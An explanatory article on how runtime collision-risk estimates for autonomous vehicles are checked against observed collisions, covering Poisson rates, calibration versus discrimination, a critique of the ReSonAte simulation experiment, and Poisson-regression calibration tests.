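# Checking runtime collision-risk estimates against observed collisions

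## Collision rates, collision probabilities and what calibration means

A runtime risk estimate is a number that an autonomous vehicle or robot computes while it operates to express how likely, or how frequent, a harmful event is under present conditions. For road vehicles, the event is usually a collision. Engineers use these estimates to decide when a vehicle should slow down, change its path, stop or hand control to a person. Unlike the accident statistics of a whole fleet, the estimates change from second to second with the traffic, the weather and the state of the sensors. Checking whether they are right requires comparing them with the collisions that occur, which is complicated partly because "risk" can refer to several quantities with different units.

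### One vehicle and its estimate

In *CoSel*, Li, Que and colleagues (2026) describe a simulated car with four cameras. The car also receives lists of detected objects from roadside sensor units and other connected cars, so its calculations can include a pedestrian hidden behind a kiosk. A planning program proposes candidate trajectories, each combining a path with a speed profile, and picks one. Because detectors sometimes report objects that aren't there, a second program estimates the probability that each nearby road user exists. It also predicts several possible movements for each one over the next few seconds and assigns each movement a probability. The system uses these predictions to compute the chance that the car could follow a given trajectory without hitting anything.

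In an invented example, a pedestrian exists with probability 0.9 and, if real, steps into the car's path with probability 0.2. The chance of no collision with the pedestrian is then 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.82. A cyclist who is certainly there swerves into the path with probability 0.1, so the chance of no collision with the cyclist is 0.9. The system multiplies the two chances and gets about 0.74, so the collision probability for that trajectory is about 0.26. If this exceeds a fixed limit, which Li and colleagues call the risk budget, the car replaces the planner's choice with the closest candidate that stays within the limit, which may be the same path at a lower speed or a neighbouring path. The candidates always include a full stop.

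Other systems follow the same pattern. *EvoEye* (Cheng, Briand and Xie, 2026) monitors Baidu's Apollo driving software by reading the messages that pass between its modules. It outputs a score between 0 and 1 for a collision within the next three seconds, and marks the scene as unsafe when the score reaches a threshold. In *SARAD* (2026), a similar score can override the decision of a language model that drives the car, and can trigger emergency braking, lane-keeping or a minimum distance. *Online and Predictive Warning System for Forced Lane Changes using Risk Maps* (Puphal, Flade and colleagues, 2023) uses its estimate in a real test car to help advise a human driver on speed and lane changes.

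Some risk estimates combine the likelihood of a collision with its severity. *Risk Estimation for Automated Driving* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026) defines risk as the expected severity of a collision, computed from kinetic energy, and in its simulated head-on crash the value peaks at about 330,000. A count of collisions alone could not confirm or contradict such a figure, because the figure also depends on severity. The estimates discussed here concern only likelihood or frequency.

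### Rates and probabilities

Exposure is the operating time or distance over which a collision could have occurred and an observer would have counted it. A collision rate is the expected number of collisions per unit of exposure. Three collisions in 300 minutes of driving give an observed rate of 0.01 per minute, and three in 3 minutes give a rate of 1 per minute. A collision probability is the chance of at least one collision in a stated period, so unlike a rate, it cannot exceed 1.

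The stated period matters. Many methods compute the probability that two vehicles overlap at a single instant. Altendorfer and Wilkmann (2017), in *A New Approach To Estimate The Collision Probability For Automotive Applications*, point out that such values do not give the probability of a collision within, for example, the next three seconds. Adding them up over time produces a quantity measured in seconds, not a probability. They start instead from a collision rate. They simulated three million trajectories of a vehicle that begins ten metres in front of the host car, recorded when each one first crossed the host car's outline, and counted the crossings in 0.05-second intervals. Within the first six seconds, more than 60% of the trajectories had crossed the outline.

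The usual bridge from a rate to a probability is the Poisson model. *Continuous Risk Measures for Driving Support* (2023) starts from an event rate in events per second and takes the probability of an event in a very short interval to be the rate times the length of the interval. Now cut a longer period into n short slices. If the rate is constant and what happens in one slice has no bearing on the next, the chance of getting through all of them is (1 − rate × time / n) multiplied by itself n times. As the slices shrink, this product approaches exp(−rate × time), and so

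probability of at least one collision = 1 − exp(−rate × time).

The same assumptions fix the chance of every possible count. With m for rate × time, the probability of exactly k collisions is mᵏ exp(−m) / k!, which is the Poisson distribution. For one minute of driving it gives these values:

| Rate (collisions per minute) | No collision | Exactly one | Two or more | At least one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
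| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | 0.00005 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.37 | 0.26 | 0.63 |
| 2 | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.59 | 0.86 |

At a rate of 0.01 collisions per minute, the rate and the probability of at least one collision in a minute differ by only half a percent, because two collisions almost never fall in the same minute. At 2 per minute, most minutes contain more than one collision, but the probability counts each of those minutes only once. An engineer who predicts a rate of 2 and records only whether each minute had a collision will find 0.86, and may conclude that the prediction was more than double the true rate when it was correct. Predicted rates should be compared with the number of collisions, and predicted probabilities with the share of periods that had at least one.

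The formula also converts a collision probability from one period to another. A 5% chance of collision within three seconds corresponds to a rate of about 1.03 per minute, which gives a 64% chance over a full minute if the rate stays constant. If the rate varies, its integral over the period replaces rate × time. Weiss and Behl (2025), in *Probabilistic Collision Risk Estimation through Gauss-Legendre Cubature and Non-Homogeneous Poisson Processes*, use this version for a racing car overtaking an opponent, with a rate that rises and falls over a six-second manoeuvre.

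A quantity treated as a Poisson rate is not always a collision rate. Steppich and Gerdts (2026), in *Probability-Based Collision Risk Evaluation of Trajectories for Optimal Control Problems*, note that the summed likelihoods of meeting several obstacles can exceed 1, in which case the sum is not a probability. They reinterpret the sum as a Poisson intensity and its integral along the trajectory as an expected number of collisions. But the quantity they integrate over time is the probability that an obstacle occupies the area around the vehicle, so Altendorfer and Wilkmann's objection applies, and the result depends on the unit of time. An obstacle that is certain to occupy that area for two seconds contributes 2 if time is measured in seconds and 1/30 if it is measured in minutes. The total may work well for comparing trajectories, but comparing it with a count of collisions requires a conversion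 factor that can only be estimated from data.

### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is agreement between predicted risk and the frequency of the event among the cases that received that prediction. *Calibration* (Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues, 2019) gives a medical example. If a model assigns a 10% risk to each of 100 patients, about ten of them should have the disease or develop it later. A model overestimates risk when its predictions are above the observed frequency and underestimates it when they are below.

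Li and colleagues' predictor overestimated collision risk in simulation. They tested it on constant-speed trajectories in two simulated towns that were new to it, and where the predicted collision probability was 0.35, collisions occurred in 24% of cases. They describe this as erring on the safe side. Some methods overestimate risk by design. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2025), in *Collision Probability Estimation for Optimization-based Vehicular Motion Planning*, cover each vehicle's rectangular outline with slightly larger circles. This guarantees that the computed probability is never below the true one under the assumed distribution of the other vehicle's position and heading, but the estimate can still be too low if that distribution is wrong.

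Similar care is needed over what counts as "observed". Weiss and Behl compared their estimates with 2,000 opponent trajectories per overtaking manoeuvre, drawn from the same distribution that the estimates took as input, and found an average error of 0.065. This is a good test of the arithmetic, but the result would be the same if real opponents drove quite differently, so testing calibration in the full sense requires outcomes that the model did not generate.

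Discrimination is the ability of a score to rank dangerous cases above safe ones, whatever its absolute values. It is a separate property, as a small invented case makes plain. A car drives 1,000 one-minute runs in each of four conditions:

| Condition | Predicted probability | Predicted runs with a collision | Observed runs with a collision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry, daylight | 0.01 | 10 | 1 |
| Rain, daylight | 0.05 | 50 | 5 |
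| Rain, night | 0.20 | 200 | 20 |
| Rain, night, one camera blocked | 0.80 | 800 | 80 |

The score ranks the four conditions correctly, but every prediction is ten times too high. A car that stops whenever the predicted collision probability exceeds 0.1 would stop in both night conditions, although the true probability is below 0.1 in all four.

The usual measure of discrimination, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), cannot detect the fault. It is the probability that a randomly chosen case with the event has a higher score than a randomly chosen case without it, with ties counted as half. Here it is about 0.81, and dividing all the scores by ten would not change it, because their order would stay the same. Cheng and colleagues evaluate their monitor by AUROC and by the share of unsafe scenes it catches when it wrongly flags 5% of the safe ones. Both figures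 would stay the same under any distortion that preserved the order of the scores, provided the threshold moved with them. This evaluation may be enough for a warning light with a tuned threshold, but it does not justify reading a score of 0.3 as a 30% chance of a crash.

The same thing has been documented in medicine. Van Calster and colleagues compare two models of ten-year cardiovascular risk, QRISK2-2011 and NICE Framingham, which other researchers had tested on two million British patients. NICE Framingham ranked patients very slightly better, with an AUROC of 0.776 against 0.771, but it overestimated their risk, while QRISK2-2011 was well calibrated. At the traditional treatment threshold of 20%, QRISK2-2011 would select 110 of every 1,000 men aged 35 to 74 for treatment, and NICE Framingham would select 206.

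Calibration does not establish discrimination either. In the invented case, 106 of the 4,000 runs had a collision. A score fixed at 0.0265 for every run would match that overall frequency exactly, but the car could not use it to decide in which conditions to slow down.

### Why predictions need grouping

Suppose the predicted rate for a one-minute run is 1 collision per minute, and exactly one collision occurs. The probability of that outcome is 0.37 under this prediction, 0.30 under a predicted rate of 0.5 and 0.27 under a rate of 2, so the run is only weak evidence for any of these rates over the others. A run without a collision would not have refuted the prediction, since 37% of minutes have no collisions at a rate of 1. A single run can refute only a prediction that a collision is impossible or certain.

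A hundred such runs are far more informative. The three predictions now imply about 50, 100 and 200 collisions in total. A Poisson count typically varies by the square root of its expected value, here about 7, 10 and 14, so the ranges of likely totals barely overlap. An evaluator therefore groups cases with similar predictions and compares the average prediction in each group with what happened in it.

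The cases in a group should be separate events. A monitor that scores every video frame may produce thirty scores in the three seconds before a crash, and all thirty precede the same collision.

Calibration results also depend on how the runs are grouped. Suppose 200 runs, half by day and half by night, each have a predicted collision probability of 0.1, and collisions occur in 2 of the day runs and 18 of the night runs. The predictions match the overall collision rate exactly, but the rate at night is nearly twice the estimate. Van Calster and colleagues rank types of calibration by strictness. The weakest requires only that the average prediction match the overall observed rate. A stricter type requires observed frequencies to match at each level of predicted risk, and the strictest requires them to match for every combination of inputs, which they regard as utopian. A practical evaluator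 checks each level of predicted risk and also splits the runs by conditions, such as darkness, where there is reason to suspect poor calibration.

The standard plot of the result has predicted risk on the horizontal axis and observed frequency on the vertical axis, both in the same unit. Each group of cases contributes a point, or a smooth curve replaces the points. The two values are equal along the diagonal, or one-to-one line. Points below it show overestimation and points above it underestimation. The result of Li and colleagues would be a point at 0.35 across and 0.24 up, some way below the diagonal. Calibration depends on closeness to the diagonal, so estimates can follow a neat trend and still be badly wrong. The four conditions in the invented table, for example, would form a perfectly straight row of points that starts near the origin but rises only a tenth as steeply as the diagonal.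 Both axes end at 1 on a plot of probabilities but can continue past 1 on a plot of rates. An estimate may also follow the diagonal over only part of its range. In the driving simulations in *ReSonAte* (Hartsell, Ramakrishna and colleagues, 2021), predicted and observed collisions roughly agreed up to one per minute, but the predictions tended to be too high beyond that.

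## The ReSonAte experiment: predicted and observed collisions in simulated driving

ReSonAte (Runtime Safety Evaluation in Autonomous Systems) is a method for computing a collision rate from the weather, a vehicle's known faults and the outputs of its monitoring software. Hartsell and colleagues at Vanderbilt University presented it in May 2021 at SEAMS, a conference on self-adaptive software. They applied it to a simulated car and compared its predictions with the number of times the car crashed.

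### From threats to a collision rate

The method starts from a bow-tie diagram, which traces how ordinary events can turn into accidents. The threats, on the left, are common events that do no harm by themselves. Paths lead from them to a single "top event" in the middle, when the system loses control of the hazard, and then fan out to the possible consequences on the right. Along the way, the paths pass through barriers, which are safeguards, such as automatic emergency braking, that may stop a threat from becoming a collision. Safety engineers mostly use these diagrams as static pictures at the design stage. Hartsell and colleagues instead give each threat an expected frequency and each barrier a probability of success, and let both change while the vehicle drives.

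The diagram for the car covers one hazard, an obstruction in the road. The two threats are a pedestrian crossing and another vehicle in the car's path. For both threats, the first barrier is the neural network that drives the car, which has learned to slow down for people and vehicles. If it fails, the car approaches the obstruction at an unsafe speed, which is the diagram's top event. The second barrier is an emergency braking system that overrides the neural network when the car's stopping distance is longer than the distance measured by radar. If that fails too, the car crashes.

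The calculation follows the paths from left to right:

collision rate = [pedestrian threats × (1 − B1) + vehicle threats × (1 − B2)] × (1 − B3).

Threat rates are in occurrences per minute. B1 is the probability that the neural network handles a pedestrian successfully, B2 is the same probability for a vehicle, and B3 is the probability that emergency braking works once the network has failed. Hartsell and colleagues observed that the network handled pedestrians and vehicles about equally well, so they used the same value for B1 and B2.

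Suppose, with invented frequencies, that the car meets one pedestrian and two vehicles per minute, that the network handles 72% of them safely, and that the brakes prevent a collision in 83% of the remaining cases. The collision rate is then 3 × 0.28 × 0.17, or about 0.14 per minute. If both barriers always failed, it would be 3 per minute. Multiplying the failure probabilities is correct only if the barriers fail independently, which the method assumes.

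### How weather and faults set the barrier probabilities

The neural network steers using images from three forward-looking cameras, so its chance of success depends on image quality. ReSonAte infers whether a camera is blurred or blocked from two yes-or-no detectors per camera, one for a lack of sharp edges and one for large connected patches of black pixels. A seventh input comes from an "assurance monitor", a second neural network that compresses each camera image and reconstructs it. The researchers trained it on 6,000 simulator images of clear and rainy scenes. It reconstructs unfamiliar images, such as very bright ones, badly, and its output grows as evidence of unfamiliarity accumulates.

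To measure how these seven inputs affect the vehicle barrier, Hartsell and colleagues ran 300 simulations in which a vehicle blocked the car's path exactly once, no other threat occurred, and everything else was free to vary. In each run the network either slowed the car in time or did not. For the six yes-or-no inputs they then used Laplace's rule of succession:

probability of success = (successes + 1) / (trials + 2).

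The added 1 and 2 pull the estimate towards a half and keep a small sample from producing a probability of exactly zero or one. The estimated success probability is 0.270 when the right camera is blurred and 0.443 when it is not. The paper omits the underlying counts, but 19 successes in 72 blurred runs and 101 in the other 228 would give these values. The other ten camera figures also fit a total of 120 successes in 300 runs. If those counts are right, the driving network failed in 60% of the trials.

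Most of the camera effects are small. For instance, a blocked left camera lowers the probability only from 0.404 to 0.395. With about 70 runs for each fault, chance alone would often produce differences of six or seven percentage points, so only the effect of right-camera blur is clearly distinguishable from chance.

The assurance monitor's output is a continuous number, so Laplace's rule does not apply to it. Hartsell and colleagues instead fitted a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve, by maximum likelihood, choosing the curve that makes the observed successes and failures most probable. They then combined the seven inputs as if they were independent.

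*Risk-Aware Scene Sampling for Dynamic Assurance of Autonomous Systems* (Ramakrishna, Luo and colleagues, 2022) gives the fitted formula for a nearly identical car. The formula multiplies the sigmoid value by one ratio per detector, which is the success probability for that detector's current output divided by 0.4. Leaving aside a constant factor for sensor failures, the result is about 0.72 when the cameras are clear and the monitor's output is zero. The result falls to 0.44 if the right camera blurs. If the cameras stay clear but the monitor's output rises to 20, the threshold at which Ramakrishna and colleagues treat a scene as unfamiliar, the result falls to 0.42.

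Emergency braking does not use the cameras. Its success depends on the radar, whose simulated noise increases with rain, and drops to zero if the radar fails. Hartsell and colleagues estimated these values for a working radar:

| Rain (share of simulator maximum) | Braking succeeds | Braking fails |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 20% | 0.833 | 0.167 |
| 20–40% | 0.700 | 0.300 |
| 40–60% | 0.714 | 0.286 |
| 60–80% | 0.042 | 0.958 |
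| Above 80% | 0.056 | 0.944 |

With the invented three threats per minute and a blurred right camera, the predicted rate rises from about 0.5 collisions per minute just below the step at 60% to about 1.6 just above it.

### The validation runs

The car drove through 46 validation scenes in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, with the same town and route each time. The researchers set cloud, rain and standing water at random across the simulator's full range, and also brightened, blurred or partly blacked out the camera images. Each run lasted one minute. ReSonAte recomputed the collision rate at every control cycle, smoothed it with a moving average over 20 values, and averaged the result over the minute. The risk calculation takes 0.3 milliseconds, but the monitors that supply its inputs lengthen a control cycle from 0.024 to 0.217 seconds.

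This produced 608 outcomes, each pairing an average predicted rate with a number of collisions. The observed average was 0.829 collisions per minute, or about 504 collisions in total. Hartsell and colleagues describe their test systems as prototypes in which accidents are relatively common, and note that accidents in a refined product would usually come from rare combinations of faults and bad conditions. The high rate gave them plenty of collisions to count, but it also means the check covers rates far above any that would be allowed for a car on a public road.

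The 608 outcomes come from only 46 scenes, an average of about 13 runs per scene. If the estimate is wrong for a particular combination of rain and camera faults, the error recurs in every run of that scene, so the data contain less independent evidence than 608 different scenes would.

Averaging over the minute can also hide errors in the estimate. In one published run, the researchers raised the image brightness at 27 seconds and the car crashed at 38 seconds. Suppose the estimate in such a run was 0.3 per minute before the change and 1.5 after it, while the true rates were 0.6 and 1.25. Both pairs average about 0.96 over the minute, so the run would appear well calibrated even though the estimate was half the true rate for the first 27 seconds. The average also includes estimates made after a crash. The experiment therefore tests whether the estimate tracked conditions over whole minutes,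 which is easier than being correct at a given moment.

Hartsell and colleagues show six scenes separately, in order of increasingly bad weather and faults, each averaged over 20 runs:

| Scene | Predicted rate (per minute) | Observed rate (per minute) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0.84 | 0.62 |
| 4 | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 1.15 | 1.05 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 1.67 |

They interpret the last two rows as showing slight overestimation above one collision per minute. But the largest relative overestimate is in scene 3, where the predicted rate is below 1 and 35% higher than the observed rate. In scene 5 the prediction is only 10% too high. Over all six scenes, the predictions imply about 111 collisions in 120 runs, and about 100 occurred, an observed-to-expected ratio of 0.90. A Poisson count with an expected value of 111 typically varies by 10 or 11, so these scenes alone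 are compatible with a perfectly calibrated estimate, and evidence of overestimation has to come from the full set of runs.

### Comparison with a constant rate

A runtime estimate is worth computing only if it does better than a rate fixed in advance. To test this, Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's changing collision rate with a constant rate of 0.829 per minute. They calculated the probability of the observed collision counts under the Poisson model using each rate.

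For a run with two collisions, a predicted rate of 1.5 gives a probability of 0.251, and the constant rate gives 0.150. Multiplying such probabilities over 608 runs would produce an unmanageably small number, so statisticians add their natural logarithms instead. The logarithms for this run are −1.38 and −1.90, which favours the changing rate by 0.52. If the run had ended without a collision, they would have been −1.5 and −0.829, favouring the constant rate by 0.67. Over all the runs, the changing rate scores better than the constant rate only if it tends to be higher in runs with more collisions.

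The sum over all runs, called the log likelihood, was −740.7 for the constant rate and −709.8 for the changing rate. Hartsell and colleagues report a "likelihood ratio" of 30.9, but this is the difference between the two log likelihoods. The ratio is exp(30.9), or about 26 trillion. It is so large because the changing rate made a typical outcome about 5% more probable, and the ratio multiplies that small advantage 608 times. As they point out, the comparison was slightly unfair to ReSonAte, because they set the constant rate to the average of the same collisions it had to predict, and no other constant could have scored better on these data.

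The result is good evidence that ReSonAte's estimates contain information about which runs were more dangerous, but it does not show that the estimates are calibrated.

If a perfectly calibrated set of predictions beat the constant rate by 30.9 in log likelihood on the same 504 collisions, it would still win by about 12 after every prediction was made 30% too high. The increase would add ln 1.3, or 0.262, for each observed collision, a total of 132, and subtract 0.3 for each collision originally predicted, a total of 151. The net loss would be 19.

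### The two fitted lines

To check calibration, Hartsell and colleagues divided the runs into groups with similar predictions, plotted the group averages, and added two straight lines fitted by least squares, the method that minimises the sum of squared vertical distances between the points and the line. Over all the data, the line is

observed rate = 0.283 + 0.520 × predicted rate.

Over only those runs with a predicted rate of at most 1.0, it is

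observed rate = 0.159 + 0.848 × predicted rate.

For a calibrated estimate the constant, or calibration intercept, would be 0 and the calibration slope would be 1, both on the plain scale of collisions per minute. The lines imply these observed rates:

| Predicted rate | Line over all runs | Line over predictions up to 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.39 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 0.54 | 0.58 |
| 1.0 | 0.80 | 1.01 |
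| 2.0 | 1.32 | – |
| 3.0 | 1.84 | – |

Hartsell and colleagues conclude that the second line is closer to the desired one-to-one correspondence and that ReSonAte tends to overestimate when its predicted rate exceeds 1.0. The first line supports the claim of overestimation. It gives about 1.3 collisions per minute where ReSonAte predicted two, and about 1.8 where it predicted three.

The agreement below 1.0 is weaker than the slope of 0.848 suggests, because the second line's intercept is above zero. At a predicted rate of 0.2, the line gives 0.33, or about five collisions for every three predicted, and it stays above the predicted rate until that rate reaches 1. The two mildest scenes in the earlier table also had more collisions than predicted, though chance could explain the difference. Hartsell and colleagues do not discuss this underestimation, but it would be more dangerous than false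 alarms in heavy rain for a vehicle that relied on the estimate to decide when it was safe to continue.

The first line also allows an estimate of the overall error, because a least-squares line passes through the average of its data. If Hartsell and colleagues fitted it to the 608 runs and not to the group averages, the observed average of 0.829 implies an average prediction of about 1.05, which is 27% too high. Dividing every prediction by 1.27 would then raise the log likelihood by about 15, half of ReSonAte's gain over the constant rate, without any new information about the weather or the cameras.

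### How far the lines can be trusted

The paper gives the equations of the two lines only inside the plot and reports no confidence intervals, so a reader cannot tell whether the slope of 0.848 differs from 1 by more than chance. This slope, fitted over the restricted range, is probably quite uncertain. Suppose, for illustration, that 350 runs had predictions of at most 1.0, that those predictions had a standard deviation of 0.25, and that the runs averaged 0.6 collisions. The 95% interval would then be about 0.848 ± 0.3, which includes 1 and very nearly includes 0.520. Ordinary least squares also treats every run as equally noisy, but collision counts vary more at higher rates. A regression designed for counts would account for this.

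Hartsell and colleagues give no reason for dividing the data at 1.0 collisions per minute and apparently chose the value after seeing the plot. Nothing in the calculation changes at that rate, and a different cut would have produced a different slope. When researchers choose a range because its points lie close to the diagonal, the fit within that range will tend to look better than it would on new data. "Accurate up to one per minute" therefore describes only these 608 runs. Treating it as a limit within which the estimate is valid would require fixing the cut in advance and testing it on new runs. Other researchers could do this because the code for the car experiment is public.

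Hartsell and colleagues also used a few of the 46 validation scenes to estimate the conditional probabilities, and they don't identify which. Probabilities fitted to a scene will usually match its outcomes better than those of an unseen scene, so the reuse probably makes the estimates look more accurate than they are. Repeating the analysis without those scenes would show by how much. Even the remaining scenes had the same town, route and kinds of fault, so the experiment cannot show how well the estimate would work in another town or in a real car.

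Hartsell and colleagues did not test any explanation for the overestimation. Two possible causes are the assumption that barriers and inputs are independent and the emergency-braking estimate for heavy rain. The values 0.042 and 0.056 may come from very few runs, since Laplace's rule gives them when there are no successes in 22 and 16 trials. If the brakes actually worked 30% of the time in heavy rain, every prediction for that weather would be about 35% too high, and the highest predictions are likely to occur there. Counting top events as well as collisions in the simulator's validation runs would show how often the driving network failed and how often the brakes then failed, and so which of the two probabilities was wrong.

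### The underwater vehicle and later work

Hartsell and colleagues also applied ReSonAte to a simulated underwater vehicle that follows a pipeline and avoids obstacles. In this system, the threat is an obstacle closer than 30 metres and the top event is an obstacle closer than 5 metres. They estimated the conditional probabilities from 350 simulations. In the one run they present, a thruster drops to 60% efficiency after 45 seconds and the estimated likelihood of collision rises to 0.25. It falls to 0.15 once the vehicle has redistributed the work among its other thrusters. The estimate moves in the expected direction both times, but one run is not enough to tell whether 0.25 was the right value. Hartsell and colleagues wrote that they were still validating the likelihoods over a large number of simulations.

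Four months later, *Fault-Adaptive Autonomy in Systems with Learning-Enabled Components* (Stojcsics, Boursinos and colleagues, 2021) reported more than 400 simulated runs with the same type of underwater vehicle. Stojcsics is also one of the ReSonAte researchers. The study was about detecting and adapting to thruster faults. It measured fault-detection accuracy, mission time and distance from the planned path, and did not supply the missing comparison of predicted and observed collisions.

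The 2022 study by Ramakrishna and colleagues used ReSonAte's collision rate to help find dangerous scenes for testing. They added the average rate in each scene to a score for traffic violations and classed the scene as high-risk if the total exceeded 0.65. Violations were rare even in high-risk scenes, which they attribute to a well-trained driving network and effective emergency braking. But the collision rate is supposed to account for the success of both barriers, so it should have been low if they worked that well. The finding may be further evidence of overestimation, but it is indirect because ReSonAte predicts collisions, while the score counted missed stop signs, missed red lights and departures from the route.

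Two Vanderbilt dissertations extend the method. Hartsell (2021), in *Safety Assurance Techniques for Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems*, uses the changing risk estimate to re-evaluate the arguments for a system's safety while it operates. *Dynamic Safety Assurance of Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* adds a component that chooses a control action to lower the risk, and demonstrates the framework in CARLA and on a small remote-controlled car. Neither abstract includes new calibration results. Vanderbilt University's project page, *Dynamic Assurance*, refers only to the two original simulations, so the 608 runs from 2021 remain the main evidence on whether ReSonAte's risk estimates are accurate.

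Calibration also remains unresolved for newer estimators from other groups. Weiss and Behl judge accuracy by the mean absolute error, which ignores whether a prediction was too high or too low and averages over all levels of risk. An estimator with ReSonAte's pattern, too low in mild conditions and too high in severe ones, could score the same as one whose errors had no pattern. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a monitor that predicts collision risk from the internal outputs of a driving network. Braking in response to its estimates reduced collisions in simulation, but the paper lists calibrating the predicted risk as a possible extension.

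## Testing for a slope of one with collision counts

Hartsell and colleagues compared ReSonAte's fitted lines with the diagonal by eye, but a statistical test can replace that judgement. If an estimate is calibrated, a regression of observed outcomes on predictions has an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1, apart from chance variation. An evaluator fits the regression and tests whether the data are compatible with both values jointly. Economists have tested forecasts this way since the 1960s, and medical statisticians do much the same with risk models. Collision counts need a slightly different regression.

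### Economic forecasts and medical risk models

Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*, studied business forecasts of figures such as US gross national product (GNP) and industrial production. They plotted each prediction against the value that later came about and fitted

realised value = a + b × predicted value

by least squares. They put the prediction on the right-hand side because it is available first. Their test takes a = 0 and b = 1 as a joint hypothesis, and if the data reject it, separate tests show whether the average or the slope is at fault.

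The slope has a simple relation to the forecast errors. If the error is the realised value minus the prediction, then

b = 1 + covariance(error, prediction) / variance(prediction),

so the slope is 1 only when the errors are uncorrelated with the predictions. If high predictions tend to be too high and low ones too low, the covariance is negative and the slope falls below 1. Mincer and Zarnowitz used the same quantities to divide the mean squared error into three parts:

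mean squared error = (average error)² + (1 − b)² × variance of predictions + residual variance.

A forecaster can remove the average error by adding a constant to every prediction, and can remove the slope term by moving all the predictions towards or away from their average. The residual variance remains after any linear correction. In one set of GNP forecasts for 1953 to 1963, the average prediction was $459.9 billion and the average outcome was $458.1 billion, a difference of less than half a percent. But the slope was 0.925, and the slope term made up 55% of the mean squared error, so comparing only the averages would have missed most of the correctable error.

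Economists still use the test. In *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, Seong and Lee (2025) found that the bank's forecasts four quarters ahead had an average error of only 0.13 percentage points, which chance could easily explain. But the slope was 0.42, and the joint test rejected calibration.

In medicine the outcome is usually yes or no, so statisticians replace the straight line with a logistic regression, which relates the log odds of the event to the log odds of the predicted risk. The odds are the probability of the event divided by the probability of no event. The targets are again an intercept of 0 and a slope of 1. Van Calster and colleagues describe a model for coronary artery disease fitted to 5,677 patients in Europe and America. Among 4,888 patients in Innsbruck, the intercept was −1.04 and the slope 0.63, so the model overestimated risk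 on average and its predictions were too extreme. The slope implies that when the predicted odds for two patients differed by a factor of 10, the actual odds differed by a factor of only about 4.

### Poisson regression

A logistic regression cannot handle a run with three collisions, and ordinary least squares gives equal weight to runs whose counts are not equally variable. Poisson regression avoids both problems. Its calibration form is

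log E[count] = a + b × log(predicted count),

where E[count] is the expected number of collisions, the logarithms are natural and the predicted count is the predicted rate times the exposure. The fitting program estimates a and b by maximum likelihood under the Poisson distribution. Brentnall and Cuzick (2020), in *Risk Models for Breast Cancer and Their Validation*, use this regression to check predicted cancer cases, and De Cock Campo (2023), in *Towards reliable predictive analytics*, derives it as one case of a method that covers many types of outcome.

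Without the logarithms, the equation becomes

expected count = eᵃ × (predicted count)ᵇ.

If the estimates are calibrated, a = 0 and b = 1, so the expected count equals the predicted count. If b is 0.75, expected collisions rise by only 68% when the prediction doubles, because 2 to the power 0.75 is 1.68. If b is 0, the expected count is the same whatever the prediction. The logarithm of zero is undefined, so the regression cannot include runs with a predicted rate of exactly zero. The evaluator has to check those runs separately, and a single collision among them shows that the prediction was wrong.

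Now fix b at 1 and estimate only a. The best-fitting line must then predict as many collisions in total as occurred, so eᵃ times the sum of the predicted counts equals the observed total. That makes eᵃ the observed-to-expected ratio:

O/E = observed collisions / sum of predicted collisions.

Road engineers call this ratio a calibration factor. According to *Appendix HSM Part C*, from the US Highway Safety Manual, they divide the crashes observed at a set of sites by the number a model predicts there, and a result of 1.00 means the two agree. *The Calibrator* (Lyon, Persaud and Gross, 2018) describes a spreadsheet tool that can fit a constant factor or, where one factor does not suit all the sites, a calibration function.

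### An invented example

Suppose a car completes 400 one-minute simulated runs, 100 at each of four predicted collision rates. The last column gives the exact 95% Poisson interval for the expected number of collisions, calculated from the observed count alone.

| Predicted rate (per minute) | Predicted collisions | Observed collisions | O/E | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 20 | 21 | 1.05 | 13–32 |
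| 0.6 | 60 | 58 | 0.97 | 44–75 |
| 1.2 | 120 | 95 | 0.79 | 77–116 |
| 2.0 | 200 | 130 | 0.65 | 109–154 |
| All runs | 400 | 304 | 0.76 | 271–340 |

Overall, the car had 24% fewer collisions than predicted, but no single correction factor would fix the estimate. Multiplying every prediction by 0.76 would turn the accurate prediction of 20 into 15 and still leave the prediction of 200 too high, at 152.

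Poisson regression on the 400 runs gives a slope of 0.75, with a 95% interval from 0.59 to 0.92, and an intercept of −0.23. The fitted line implies about 24, 54, 92 and 134 collisions in the four groups, all close to the observed counts.

The joint test compares this line with the calibrated one. The evaluator calculates the log likelihood of the counts with a and b at their fitted values, calculates it again with a = 0 and b = 1, and doubles the difference. If the estimate is calibrated, the result follows a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom and exceeds 6.0 5% of the time. Here the result is 32.9, and a value at least that large would arise by chance about seven times in 100 million. The overall excess of predictions accounts for 25.1 and the slope for 7.7. A slope contribution at least that large would arise by chance about once in 200 times.

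The intercept is easy to misread because it depends on how the runs are grouped. It is the logarithm of the ratio of expected to predicted collisions where the predicted count is 1, which for one-minute runs means a rate of 1 per minute. If the evaluator treated each group of 100 runs as one observation, with predicted counts from 20 to 200, the slope would still be 0.75 but the intercept would be +0.91. That looks like severe underestimation, but the data and the fitted line are the same, and a predicted count of 1 in 100 minutes is far below any in the data. The joint test gives the same result with either grouping. O/E is a safer measure of the average error than the intercept. De Cock Campo and many medical statisticians report the intercept with the slope fixed at 1, which here is the logarithm of 0.76, or −0.27.

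The scale of the slope matters as well. A least-squares line through the same data on the plain scale is

observed rate = 0.17 + 0.59 × predicted rate.

Both 0.59 and 0.75 are correct descriptions of these counts, and a report that gives a slope without its scale is ambiguous.

The expected total must be a sum of predicted rates times exposure, not a sum of probabilities. Brentnall and Cuzick warn that some cancer studies have summed the probabilities of at least one event, which makes the expected number too small. In the example, the probabilities of at least one collision in a minute are 0.18, 0.45, 0.70 and 0.86 in the four groups, which add up to about 220 over the 400 runs. Dividing the 304 observed collisions by 220 gives 1.38, so an estimate that was too high would appear too low. If the log records only whether each minute had a collision, Brentnall and Cuzick advise dividing the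 time into segments short enough that a second event is unlikely.

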